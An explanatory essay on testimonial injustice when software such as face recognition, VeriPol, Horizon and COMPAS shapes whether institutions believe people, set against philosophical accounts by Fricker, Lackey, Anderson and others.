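# Testimonial injustice when AI systems judge whether people are telling the truth

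## Which AI systems judge people's claims, and how do they do it?

Testimonial injustice is the wrong a speaker suffers when a hearer, out of prejudice about the speaker's social group, gives their word less credit than it deserves. Philosophers developed the idea for encounters between people, such as a witness and a jury or a patient and a doctor. Public bodies and companies now use software in many such encounters. It can affect whether police pursue a robbery report, whether an asylum claim looks consistent, whether a doctor prescribes a painkiller, and whether a suspended user gets an account back.

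A New York case shows how a person's denial can conflict with a face recognition match. In April 2025 police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in a Manhattan building two months earlier. The New York Times reported in 2025 that an investigator had uploaded a still from surveillance footage to a face recognition system, which turns the contours of a face into data points and searches police photographs for the statistically most similar faces. An examiner chose Williams from the candidates. Detectives put his picture in an array of six, and the victim picked it out. When they showed Williams the surveillance images, he swore that he was not the man in them. "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you," the detective replied, and asked what would happen if he pulled Williams's employment records. Williams told him to pull them. The police charged him the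 next day.

Williams was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and his phone had been about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail before the case failed in July. The victim was shown his photograph because of the software's match, and by the time anyone asked Williams for his side, the detective regarded a denial as what any suspect would say. The software had not assessed whether he was lying, and the match was not the only evidence against him.

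### Testimony and credibility

Williams's denial was testimony, meaning an assertion that a person offers to someone else as a reason to believe it, in court or out of it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as testimony, and *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (Gray, 2023) contrasts two definitions. C. A. J. Coady's requires that the speaker actually has the competence and authority to speak on the matter, and that the statement bears on an open question about which the hearers need evidence. Peter Graham's requires only that the speaker intends the audience to see them as qualified, and believes that the statement bears on a question the audience needs help with. Even under Graham's definition, the speaker must have some idea of what question they are helping to answer, and with some software they have none.

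A speaker's credibility is how far a hearer takes their word to be true, and their reliability is how often what they say is true. Hearers can rarely observe reliability directly, so they have to estimate it from signs such as how detailed and consistent a story is, or the speaker's manner and reputation. If the estimate is too low, the speaker suffers a credibility deficit, which means they receive less credibility than their reliability and evidence warrant.

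Institutions routinely make these estimates because the documents that would settle the matter often don't exist. People who flee persecution seldom carry proof of it, a robbery in an empty street leaves no record, and no scan measures pain. An office can't suspend judgement either, since not accepting a claim in practice means refusing it. Much of the appeal of software comes from the volume of claims. Spain alone registers around 60,000 violent robberies a year, and an experienced officer can question only a limited number of complainants closely.

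### Four kinds of system

| Kind of system | Input | Output | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth classifier | The statement, or the speaker's face, voice or typing | A label or score for truthfulness | Police, border guards, insurers |
| Competing score or flag | Information from elsewhere: an image, accounts, past records | A match, a risk score, an alert | Police, courts, benefit offices, clinicians |
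| Filter | Interviews, complaints or messages, often in bulk | A summary, a ranking, a queue | The official who reads next |
| General language model | Any of these, plus a written instruction | A verdict, a label or a reply in prose | Platforms, help desks, caseworkers, or the speaker directly |

Unlike the other rows, the last row describes a technology rather than a task. Depending on its instructions, a language model can score truthfulness, produce a finding that is weighed against someone's word, or summarize an account before an official sees it.

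A trained classifier learns from examples labelled by people which features appear more often under one label than the other, then combines the weights of those features in a new case into a score. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and further training shapes which answers it gives. Given a statement and an instruction, it generates its verdict word by word as a likely continuation.

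VeriPol is a well-documented truth classifier that Spain's National Police presented in 2018 as a detector of false robbery reports and stopped using in October 2024. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), its developers trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015, 534 true and 588 false. They dropped words that appeared in under 1% or over 99% of the reports, then used regression to find which of the remaining words were associated with each label. The words "lawyer", "insurance" and "barely" made VeriPol more likely to classify a report as false, while mentions of a bus or a number plate made it more likely to classify the report as true. None of these words is itself evidence of lying, since someone whose insurer wants a police report, for example, has an honest reason to mention insurance.

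VeriPol's training reports all came from closed cases, which according to Scientific American meant that a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to making the story up. The examples therefore left out truthful victims whose robber was never caught, presumably a large group. According to the developers' figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, VeriPol labelled 5 in 100 true reports in the training data as false and 11 in 100 false reports as true. In 2019 officers ran 49,702 reports through the tool and concluded, using it together with other means, that 2,338 were false. If the 5-in-100 error rate held in ordinary use and the other 47,000 or so reports were all true, the tool would have labelled nearly 2,400 honest victims' reports as false, about as many as the false reports the police found. Some of those other reports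 were surely false, so this is only a rough estimate.

Another problem was that police officers wrote the reports, so VeriPol analysed an officer's wording of what the complainant had said. University of Valencia researchers made this point in a critical study a month before the force dropped the tool, but the Interior Ministry's stated reason for dropping it was that its results had no validity in court.

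Competing scores and flags are produced without examining the person's statement. The face search in Williams's case compared pictures, so it would have returned the same candidates whatever he said. The conflict arises later, when an official has to weigh the output against a denial. In September 2023 a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger at a casino whose face recognition software had matched him with a man barred for sleeping on the premises. Killinger said he was not that man. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes body-camera footage in which the officer allows that there could be a doppelgänger, then goes back to the software's "100%" match. A lawsuit over the arrest was still running three years later, and *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that the dispute over the city's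 liability is about how it trained its officers. The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on a face match.

American courts have begun to limit arrests based on a face match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a face match and who later showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). That rule might not have helped Williams, because the police also had an eyewitness, who chose from an array that the match had helped to fill.

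Many other outputs also serve as evidence for or against what a person says. A risk score uses patterns in other people's records to estimate how likely an event is for a given person, such as a new offence or a fraudulent claim. Clinicians in the United States see scores for the risk of opioid misuse alongside a patient's own account of pain. An accounting system that shows a shortfall contradicts the clerk who says no money is missing, even though nobody designed the system to assess clerks.

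Filters summarise or rank people's claims before the decision-maker reads them. The UK Home Office, for example, has tried out a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The summary determines what information the reader has to judge from, though it makes no finding about truth. Suppose an applicant gives two different dates for an arrest and explains that she was converting from another calendar. If the summary keeps both dates but omits the explanation, the caseworker will see a contradiction that the applicant had in fact explained. Ranking tools can keep a claim from being read at all, because an official who runs out of time may never open the files at the bottom of the queue.

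General language models can judge claims without being trained on a set of labelled lies. An online platform can give a model its rules, a user's posts and the user's appeal, and ask whether to restore the account. A health service can use one to sort patients by urgency from their own descriptions of their symptoms, and a newsroom can use one to check a claim against its archive. These models are easy to set up but rather hard to inspect. VeriPol had a list of weighted words that a critic could in principle examine, whereas whoever runs a language model can change its behaviour by rewriting a sentence of the instruction. An instruction to list the inconsistencies in a person's statement, for example, encourages a sceptical reading from the start. The model will also generate reasons for its verdict on request, but they may not describe what produced it.

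### Obviation, diminishment and impugnment

Gray's chapter in Groß and Jordan's *KI-Realitäten*, a collection on the social setting of machine learning, classifies systems by what happens to the testimony rather than by how the software works. She covers only government systems that produce an output about a particular individual and "test or contest" that person's account. She identifies three "evidentiary manoeuvres" among these systems.

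In obviation, the authority largely discards testimony as evidence and works instead from the body, stored records or statistical inference. One of Gray's examples is a tool that American courts and prisons have used to predict reoffending, which computes its scores from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of these themselves, but Gray argues that their answers aren't testimony. A defendant who has to say how often he got into fights at school can't add context and doesn't know what open question his answer will help to settle, so the answer doesn't meet even Graham's looser definition of testimony. The authority treats him as a source of information, like a fingerprint, rather than as an informant.

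When testimony is diminished, it is still considered but carries less weight against other evidence. Gray's main case is the British Post Office scandal. The Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls that did not exist, and hundreds of workers were wrongfully prosecuted for theft, fraud and false accounting. The courts later found that Horizon had been wrongly presented as reliable. In effect, defendants had to prove that no money had gone missing. Gray also discusses the Dutch childcare benefit affair, in which officials used a system to flag possibly fraudulent claims. The problem there may have been selective trust, with decision-makers following the output more readily when it fitted a stereotype they already held. Gray argues more broadly that credibility is comparative, so trusting a machine too much lowers the credibility of anyone who contradicts it. Miranda Fricker, who introduced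 the term testimonial injustice, holds instead that credibility is not a finite good, and that giving one party too much of it does not have to leave another with too little.

Impugnment challenges the quality of the testimony itself, sometimes when no evidence contradicts it. For example, iBorderCtrl, a project funded by the European Commission, aimed to detect deception in travellers from tiny facial movements. Psychologists have objected that no definitive and reliable cues to deception exist. Gray also worries that the training data that teach a system what honesty looks like may come from recordings of people whom officials rightly believe, and that the system then disadvantages others who look different. She calls this epistemic extraction, and the people who supply the data cannot refuse.

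Truth classifiers impugn testimony by judging it likely to be false. VeriPol is one of these, although the text it judged was an officer's paraphrase. Other systems produce scores or records that compete with a person's account but don't measure whether anyone is lying. Horizon diminished the clerks' testimony, so that it carried less weight, while the reoffending score obviates the defendant's account by making it unnecessary. Both arguably happened to Williams, since the search identified him without asking him anything and his denial then counted for little.

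Filters fit the scheme less well. Gray does not discuss them, and a summary neither throws testimony out nor sets evidence against it. The official may believe everything in the summary, but it may omit a sentence that mattered. Obviation is the closest match for what the summary omits. Language models have no fixed place in the scheme, because the manoeuvre they carry out depends on their instructions.

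Diminishment and impugnment differ in practice in how the speaker can reply, though they can look similar because a low mark for quality also lowers the weight of what someone says. A clerk can challenge the ledger by asking for the transaction logs, but a traveller with a high deception score has no competing fact to rebut and can only repeat the statement that the system has already marked down.

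### Why better listening may not be enough

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice is a virtue in the listener, who notices when prejudice may be lowering their estimate of a speaker's credibility and corrects for it. Other philosophers have extended the idea to institutions, which might also cultivate humility and open-mindedness. Gray argues that neither individual nor institutional virtue will remedy the harms of government AI, and gives four reasons.

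- Governments adopt these systems for political and commercial reasons that have little to do with how anyone listens. In the Dutch case officials worked under pressure to recover more money than the system cost.
- The judgement is spread over developers, suppliers, data, software and staff, so there may be no single hearer whose character could be improved.
- Bureaucracy divides labour in a way that separates a decision from its effects, and the people it disbelieves often depend on it for their basic needs. Their weak position comes partly from that dependence and would survive a change in attitudes.
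- Automation tends to remove the discretion that a fair-minded official would need. An institution may also prefer not to know, in which case the exclusion of awkward testimony is deliberate and no one has made an error that virtue could correct.

She concludes that redress must come from democratic control and stronger political and socioeconomic rights for the people subject to decisions. Her argument is conceptual and draws on known scandals. It gives good reason to doubt that virtue is enough, but much less reason to think that virtue makes no difference. Williams had invited the detective to look up his employment records, and a more curious detective might have checked them before charging him. Still, police in Detroit and Indiana may not put a person matched by facial recognition in a photo array until other evidence connects that person to the crime. That rule, which New York lacked,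 would have protected Williams even from an incurious detective.

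## What is testimonial injustice, and when is disbelief fair?

The detective did not believe Trevis Williams, who was telling the truth, but that alone doesn't make it a testimonial injustice. People disbelieve honest speakers for many reasons, and philosophers disagree about which of those reasons make the disbelief a wrong to the speaker as well as a mistake. Most of the debate starts from *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of Fricker's (2007) book on the subject. In what she calls the central case, a speaker suffers testimonial injustice if and only if the hearer's identity prejudice, meaning prejudice about people as members of a social group, causes a credibility deficit.

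### Fricker's account

The condition has two parts, a credibility deficit and prejudice. Fricker measures the deficit against the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. *Credibility Deficits, Memory Errors and the Criminal Trial*, a paper on eyewitnesses discussed below, quotes her narrow definition of prejudice, which is roughly a judgement that resists counter-evidence because the person making it has some emotional stake in it. Hearers have to generalise about kinds of people, since they often know little else about a stranger who tells them something, and doing so isn't prejudice in itself. Fricker thinks prejudice usually lowers a speaker's credibility somewhat rather than making the hearer reject a statement outright. The loss matters when it takes the speaker below the point at which the hearer would have believed them.

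Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that her attacker led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a childhood accident. When the prosecutor asks why he did so many chores for her without pay, Robinson says that he felt sorry for her. His honesty harms his case, because the white jurors can't tolerate a black man pitying a white girl. They convict him, and guards later shoot him dead, reportedly as he tries to escape. Fricker stresses that the jurors sincerely judge Robinson guilty, so prejudice has affected their judgement of the evidence as well as their willingness to act on it.

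Robinson's case is systematic, in Fricker's terms, because he faces racial prejudice in work, law, politics and every other part of life. Other cases are incidental. Referees at a science journal might have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method and discount every researcher who uses it. Fricker counts this as testimonial injustice, though the prejudice concerns a method rather than a social identity and does the researchers no harm outside their field. So her "if and only if" describes the central case, and the wider category includes any credibility deficit caused by prejudice. Incidental cases can still ruin someone's life if they recur often enough in a pursuit that their life depends on.

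According to Fricker, the harm is that prejudice wrongs the speaker as a knower, and being able to give knowledge to others is part of what people value in a human being. *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices* (Luzzi, 2023) quotes a passage in which she calls this a demotion "from informant to source of information". Further harms often follow. Speakers may lose confidence in things they know, lose a job or, like Robinson, lose their liberty. The hearer also misses out on knowledge.

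Critics have pointed out that the idea of demotion fits Robinson rather badly. The jurors took him for a liar, and a liar has to know the facts and be able to build a story around them, so the jurors credited him with a good deal of mental agency. This objection to Fricker's description seems right, but it doesn't make the jurors' treatment of Robinson any less insulting.

Prejudice can also keep people from asking members of some group what they know, which Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, imagines male scientists who form no opinion of their female colleagues' reliability because unconscious sexism keeps them from intending to rely on them. The men therefore haven't rated the women too low, but the women still lose their part in the research.

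Kristie Dotson describes two related kinds of silencing, testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering. In quieting, an audience "fails to identify a speaker as a knower" (quoted in Lackey, 2020, *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice*). Dotson draws on Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that stigmatising images of black women keep audiences from seeing their competence. In smothering, the speaker cuts her own testimony short because she has good reason to expect that the audience won't take it seriously. For example, a patient who has learned that doctors stop examining her once she mentions anxiety may stop mentioning it. Smothering leaves no rejected statement, so searching records of what people said will not find it.

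Hermeneutical injustice is a different wrong. It occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts that members of some group need to understand their own experience or explain it to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of post-partum depression. Before doctors recognised the condition, women who had it faced suspicion from their husbands and doctors.

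### Innocent error and justified distrust

Many mistakes about speakers fall outside Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice. In one of her examples, an ethicist looks up a man on the web and finds him listed under medical sciences. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. When he later criticises a theory in her specialism, she gives his opinion less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. Fricker holds that this does him no testimonial injustice, because the error is innocent. She says the same of a version in which the ethicist searched carelessly, because the mistake would be stupid and the ethicist's own fault, but would involve no ethical failing towards him. Fricker admits that this is largely a choice of terminology, and that others may prefer to call such errors a weak form of testimonial injustice.

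Justified distrust is outside the definition for another reason: the speaker gets as much credibility as the evidence supports. An insurer that has caught a customer inventing two burglaries can reasonably ask for more than his word about a third. If the third burglary did happen, the insurer disbelieves a customer who is telling the truth, but its judgement still matches its evidence.

That verdict depends on how a credibility deficit is measured. *Credibility Deficits, Memory Errors and the Criminal Trial* compares the credibility people receive with how knowledgeable and reasonable they are, regardless of the hearer's evidence. It cites Fricker's example of the television detective Columbo, whose bumbling manner gives suspects good evidence that he is no threat. They underestimate him, so he has a credibility deficit, but they are not being unreasonable. By this measure, the honest burglary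 victim arguably has a deficit too, though the insurer is still not to blame for it.

### Can too much credibility wrong someone?

Fricker considered credibility excess but mostly set it aside, partly because she thinks credibility isn't a finite good. Excess can be a burden, for instance to a family doctor whose patients expect specialist answers, but it doesn't insult him as a knower. Her one exception is a member of a ruling elite whom everyone has flattered since childhood. He may become so arrogant that he can no longer learn from criticism, and the excesses have then wronged him cumulatively, though no single one did.

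José Medina agrees that credibility isn't scarce but argues that people judge it by comparison. In passages quoted in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice* (Gonzales Rose, 2024), he says that trusting some speakers more than they deserve means trusting others less by contrast. In Robinson's trial, the judge and the lawyers treat Mayella Ewell as someone to be believed, which supports the jury's distrust of Robinson. Gonzales Rose extends the point to police witnesses in real trials. She uses the term "transferred epistemic harm" for the harm to the defendant when jurors believe an officer too readily.

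Lackey goes further and argues that giving one person more credibility sometimes requires giving another less. If a woman reports that a man raped her during their only sexual encounter, and he says that they had consensual sex several times, an innocent mistake could hardly explain the conflict, so believing one of them means disbelieving the other. In a variation on her example of the scientists, the men rate the women's reliability correctly but rate their own even higher, for no good reason, and so never accept the women's word.

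A defender of Fricker can reply that these women do suffer a deficit. If credibility is how far a hearer takes someone's word to be true, then a man who calls a colleague reliable and still won't believe her has given her too little of it. His inflated view of himself causes this deficit, which is the wrong done to her. This reply handles most conflicts between two speakers, but not cases where the excess is itself the insult, since these don't require anyone to believe the speaker too little. Lackey's example is someone who assumes that a black man must know a lot about drugs because he is black. Emmalon Davis similarly describes people whom others call on, against their will, to speak for their whole social group.

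Expert testimony is a harder case. Lackey discusses Audrey Edmunds, a caregiver tried in 1996 over the death of a baby. Doctors at the time held that three neurological symptoms could only come from shaking, and a jury convicted her of reckless homicide on their testimony alone. From 2001, research showed that infection or illness could cause the same symptoms. Lackey argues that jurors in such cases gave experts so much credibility that no defence evidence could have counted against their testimony. But medical opinion was part of the jurors' evidence, and it is hard to say how a lay juror in 1996 should have known to discount it. Courts were more clearly at fault for continuing to convict people after the science had changed.

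Lackey uses the term "agential testimonial injustice" for cases where hearers give excess credibility to testimony obtained by denying or subverting the speaker's control over what they say. Her strongest cases involve testimony extracted by the authorities. Juan Rivera was 19 and had been in special education when detectives in Illinois questioned him about the rape and murder of an 11-year-old girl. According to *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice*, he denied any knowledge of the crime for four days. Around midnight on the fourth day, he broke down and reportedly nodded when asked whether he had done it. Jail staff then saw him hitting his head against his cell wall, an episode later described as psychotic. Within hours, he signed a confession that investigators had typed and that was full of errors. A jury convicted him even though DNA from the scene excluded him.

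Rivera's denials did suffer a credibility deficit, but that description leaves out how the police obtained the statement that the jury preferred. The pattern also extends beyond suspects. *Criminal Testimonial Injustice*, a review of Lackey's later book, reports her observation that people discount victims of sexual assault when they make a complaint and credit them when they withdraw it.

### Deficits without prejudice, and prejudice without a deficit

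The paper on eyewitnesses argues that ordinary facts about memory can produce much the same harm as prejudice. People who hear a false detail about an event after witnessing it often come to remember the detail sincerely, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. This happens because memory assembles an event from scattered traces instead of retrieving a stored recording. The same flexibility also makes people better witnesses, because it helps them foresee what is about to happen and pay attention to it. But studies find that jurors trust the rest of a witness's account less when someone refutes even a trivial detail.

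Anyone can suffer this kind of deficit, but *Credibility Deficits, Memory Errors and the Criminal Trial* argues that stereotypes make it more likely for some people. Psychologists have found that people notice and remember behaviour that fits a stereotype, read ambiguous behaviour as confirming it, and attribute it to the person's character even when the situation would explain it equally well. In the paper's invented example, Dennis, an elderly and mentally sharp care home resident, sees a member of staff stealing but gets the times wrong because another resident misinformed him. The jurors know that good witnesses make small mistakes, but their general belief that old people are less reliable makes them remember this one and see it as a sign that he is unreliable, so they dismiss everything he says. By Fricker's definition they are not prejudiced, because they bear old people no ill will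 and would have changed their minds about the generalisation if their experience had been different. The example combines separate lines of research, so it shows that this sequence is plausible but not how often it happens in court.

The same paper discusses a real case from psychiatry. J.N., a young Ghanaian woman with psychotic symptoms after giving birth, became distressed about her partner and later accused the nurses of having a relationship with him. Staff diagnosed delusional jealousy. It then emerged that her partner had left her for another woman. Abdi Sanati and Michalis Kyratsous, the psychiatrists who reported the case, called it testimonial injustice. The eyewitness paper disagrees, because the staff had seen real delusions, were upset by her decline and had no stake in disbelieving her. Whether the disbelief was unjust seems to depend largely on whether somebody could easily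 have asked the partner before settling on the diagnosis.

The paper discusses dropping prejudice from the definition, but recommends a separate name for harmful credibility deficits without prejudice, so that people can recognise the harm without accusing the hearer of bigotry. That seems sensible, because dropping prejudice would make "injustice" cover both the Maycomb jury and a hearer who made the best of misleading evidence.

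Luzzi argues that prejudice can cause testimonial injustice even without a credibility deficit. In Luzzi's example, Kelly is a black lawyer with an upper-class accent. Kelly's colleague Alex gives black speakers too little credibility and upper-class speakers too much. The two prejudices happen to cancel out, so Alex believes Kelly exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Luzzi holds that Alex still wrongs Kelly, because prejudice shaped the judgement.

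One objection is that Kelly's life goes no differently than it would have with a fair-minded colleague. Luzzi replies that someone who steals your passwords and offers them for sale has wronged you even if nobody buys them. Another objection starts from Fricker's own remedy, the virtuous hearer who corrects for prejudice. Alex might avoid the injustice in the same way, though only by luck. Luzzi answers that a class prejudice offsets Alex's racial prejudice, and a second moral flaw doesn't excuse the first. Luzzi argues convincingly that Alex judges badly, but it is less clear that Kelly has the same kind of complaint as Robinson, since nobody has withheld any belief from Kelly. The example still shows that a hearer can give a speaker the correct level of credibility in one exchange and yet be judging with prejudice, since Alex will misjudge the next black speaker who lacks the accent.

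### Individual hearers and social structures

In the cases so far, any fault lay with individual hearers. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, argues that the systems a society uses to gather and assess testimony can also be unjust. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, lists the three sources of group credibility deficits that Anderson identifies, none of which requires ill will.

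- Groups have unequal access to the markers of credibility. If hearers trust fluent, educated speech, and a society gives some groups worse schools, those groups will lose credibility even with hearers who would apply the same standard to anyone.
- Ethnocentrism leads people to favour members of their own group. This can be fairly harmless between neighbours, but in a segregated society it keeps whole groups from being heard by those with power.
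- In the "shared reality bias", people who spend time together converge on a common view of things, and an outsider's report then sounds less plausible to them than it should.

If Anderson is right, a person can suffer an unjust credibility deficit even when no hearer has done anything blameworthy. That conflicts with Fricker's condition that the hearer be prejudiced. Fricker has since moved in Anderson's direction. Her keynote abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference describes a shift from a purely "transactional" account to one that includes structural cases. Watson's law journal note *Testimonial Injustice* (2025) describes a later version of Fricker's account, in which an institution itself can have a vice, either through a habitual procedure that weighs evidence in a prejudiced way or through an ethos of caring too little about the truth.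 Christman accepts the structural point but doubts that the individual and structural levels can be separated, since reforms tend to fail when the people who must carry them out don't share their aims.

### When the generalisation is true

The hardest case for all these accounts is a hearer who relies on an accurate statistic. Suppose a benefits office has sound figures showing that 30% of claims from one district are false, compared with 10% from another. An officer gives an honest claimant from the first district less credibility than she would give an otherwise identical claimant from the second. She bears no ill will toward either district, and her beliefs about them are true.

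On Fricker's account she probably does nothing wrong, as long as she would change her view if the figures changed and gives proper weight to whatever she learns about the individual. If she would have distrusted the first district whatever the figures were, her belief is a prejudice even though it is true. On the eyewitness paper's account, the honest claimant would suffer a harmful credibility deficit without prejudice. Luzzi would ask whether prejudice influenced her judgement. His argument about Alex doesn't carry over easily, because it treats group membership as irrelevant to credibility, and here it is informative. Anderson would ask why the districts differ and whether the office's procedures make an existing injustice worse.

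Lackey adds to Fricker's norm that hearers are responsible for evidence they should have had, as well as evidence they have. If the officer could have confirmed the claim with one phone call, she can't excuse herself by saying the statistic was the best evidence she had.

People can also misuse a true statistic. Before the officer reads the file, she should estimate a 70% chance that a claimant from the first district is honest. If the file contains a muddled date, and honest and dishonest claimants muddle dates equally often, her estimate should stay at 70%. But if the district's reputation leads her to assume that liars muddle dates three times as often as honest claimants, her odds of honesty fall from 7:3 to 7:9, and her estimate drops to about 44%. She has in effect counted the statistic twice, which is Dennis's problem again. The figure itself may also be less reliable than it looks,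 because offices often count claims as "false" when earlier officers didn't believe them.

Using accurate figures correctly still leaves a problem. In *On the Possibility of Testimonial Justice*, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) take a theorem first proved about risk scores and apply it to credibility. They set two conditions on a hearer. Calibration requires that, in each group, a share *p* of the people to whom she gives credibility *p* are credible. Equalised odds requires that credible people receive the same average credibility in both groups, and likewise for people who aren't credible. An officer who gives everyone their district's rate is calibrated but fails equalised odds, because honest claimants get 0.7 in one district and 0.9 in the other.

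The reason is simple algebra. Let *μ* be the share of honest claimants in a group, *a* the average credibility that its dishonest members receive, and *b* the average amount by which its honest members fall short of full credibility. Calibration makes the group's average credibility equal to *μ*, so:

*μ*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *μ*)*a* = *μ*, and therefore (1 − *μ*)*a* = *μb*.

Unless the officer makes no errors, the ratio of *a* to *b* must equal *μ*/(1 − *μ*), which is 7/3 in the first district and 9 in the second. The two districts therefore can't have the same *a* and *b*. Better evidence about individuals can reduce both errors, but unless it eliminates them, it can't equalise both across the groups.

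Stewart and Nielsen take this to suggest that testimonial injustice is unavoidable in a wide range of situations, though they allow that one could reject a condition instead. The result doesn't pose much of a problem for Fricker's account, on which an unprejudiced officer commits no testimonial injustice, however her errors are distributed. It matters more for accounts concerned with distribution. But Lackey objects to an unfair distribution of credibility when prejudice has caused it, so it isn't obvious that her view requires equal errors. The theorem does establish that a calibrated officer who makes any errors can't, on average, treat honest claimants from the two districts alike and also treat dishonest claimants from the two districts alike, however well she reasons. If she has only the district rates to go on, honest claimants from the first district are believed less than those from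 the second. An office that knows this has a strong reason to look for evidence about the individual.

### A three-part test

The accounts disagree about the word "injustice", but they direct attention to much the same facts about a case. Three questions bring these out.

1. **Was there a deficit?** Compare the credibility the speaker received with what their reliability and evidence warranted. Include people whom nobody asked, or who had reason to keep quiet.
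2. **What caused it?** It might be identity prejudice, a generalisation, excess credibility given to someone else, an institution's procedures, or a plain mistake.
3. **Should the hearer have corrected that cause?** This depends on what they knew or could have found out, at what cost, and on how much the speaker stood to lose. The hearer can be an institution.

A credibility deficit caused by identity prejudice is testimonial injustice on every account discussed here. If the deficit has another cause but the hearer should have corrected it, it is a wrong on the wider accounts. If it has another cause and nobody could reasonably have corrected it, it is a harm for which nobody is to blame. This test does not cover Kelly, who had no deficit, or cases where excess credibility is itself the insult, so those need separate attention.

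Williams suffered a credibility deficit, since his build and the location of his phone supported his denial. The detective should have checked Williams's employment records before charging him, because he could have done so and a man's liberty was at stake. It is harder to establish that identity prejudice caused the deficit. The detective might have dismissed any suspect's denial in the same words, so his reply is not by itself evidence of such prejudice. Whether this was testimonial injustice therefore remains undecided on Fricker's original account, but on the wider accounts the failure to check is enough to make it so.

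## Can a system with no beliefs commit a testimonial injustice?

Writers on AI ethics often describe software as committing testimonial injustice by itself. *Equity Bias* (2026), which proposes an ethical framework for AI design, says AI systems "commit" testimonial injustice when models trained on data from dominant groups systematically diminish other voices. But Fricker's condition requires a hearer whose identity prejudice causes a credibility deficit, and it isn't obvious that a classifier hears anyone or holds any prejudices.

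### The objection

VeriPol scored the words in a statement without treating the statement as a reason to believe something, and a face search receives no statement.

Prejudice is just as hard to attribute to a model, because Fricker's definition requires an emotional stake and a model has none. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it does resist counter-evidence, but only in the sense that a printed table of insurance premiums does.

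The objector can then pose a dilemma about a system whose output leads an official to reject a true account. If the official accepted the output out of prejudice against the speaker's group, the official committed an ordinary testimonial injustice, and the software only provided an opportunity for it. If the official had no such prejudice, Fricker's condition is not met. Any remaining errors can already be called discrimination if they affect one group more than others, or inaccuracy if they affect everyone equally. On this view, a new label would add nothing and might shift blame from people to machines.

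Anyone who alleges testimonial injustice has to show that prejudice caused the disbelief, but Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, finds that writers on health care tend to presume it. Researchers have better evidence of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, but that bias can lead a doctor to discount a patient's word without any prejudice against the patient. Hummel puts the same burden of proof on people who follow Anderson in locating the injustice in institutions. Discounting someone's word can also be warranted, for instance if a validated system is more accurate than the people it overrides.

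### Could the model itself do the wrong?

One reply is that systems do have beliefs, or something close enough. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, define belief by its function, so that, roughly, a system believes a claim if it is disposed to reason and act as though the claim were true. A risk score that guides a decision fits this definition. Ma and Valton think little would be lost by speaking of "belief-like states" instead of beliefs.

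Some philosophers hold that people can wrong each other just by what they believe, and Ma and Valton ask whether a system could do the same. Their main case is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that American courts use. It gave an 8 to Brisha Borden, a black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery. One co-author finds it intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, but the other doesn't share that intuition if we suppose that nobody ever acted on the score or learned of it.

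Even if the first co-author is right, this answers only part of the objection. A belief that wrongs someone need not be a prejudice, and Borden's score was not a judgement about whether to believe something she had said. Ma and Valton also think that, for now, the people who design or deploy a system will generally be responsible for its beliefs.

### The people who rely on the output

Anderson's structural account and Fricker's later institutional one both reject the dilemma's assumption that only an individual's prejudice can make disbelief a testimonial injustice. An office that lets a score settle cases has chosen a procedure for weighing testimony, and that procedure can be unjust even if every employee is fair-minded. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, similarly argues that the wrong lies in doctors' use of opioid risk scores as "markers of trustworthiness"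 for their patients.

In a reply to commentaries, Pozzi addresses the objection that automation bias is the core problem in such cases. Automation bias and testimonial injustice are compatible explanations. Automation bias may explain why a tired official follows a score, but the institution decides whether officials have the time and authority to overrule it. A manager who demands written reasons for departing from the score, but none for following it, makes the bias part of the procedure.

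Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, give the fullest argument that this harm differs from the familiar ones. They first distinguish being diminished as a knower from losing money, liberty or other goods. In the television series *Everybody Hates Chris*, for example, a teacher assumes that a black pupil comes from a broken, penniless home and gives him extra help. When he tells her that he has two parents who own their house, she answers, "Sure you do." He gets more help than his classmates, but she still disbelieves him because of a stereotype.

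Symons and Alvarado argue that data science tools can cause the same kind of harm when an institution wrongly ranks a tool above a person as a source of knowledge. The harm becomes an injustice when it happens because the person is in a marginal or subordinate position. Opacity makes both more likely, because people can't inspect the process to correct it.

Their real case is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down, citing his COMPAS score. Rodriguez compared his questionnaire and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that one answer had probably counted heavily against him, but the weights were a trade secret. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask for a reassessment, without effect. Symons and Alvarado argue that Rodriguez suffered hermeneutical injustice because he could not find out what had been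 done to him. They attribute the testimonial harm to the treatment of the supervisor, whose word was given less weight than the score.

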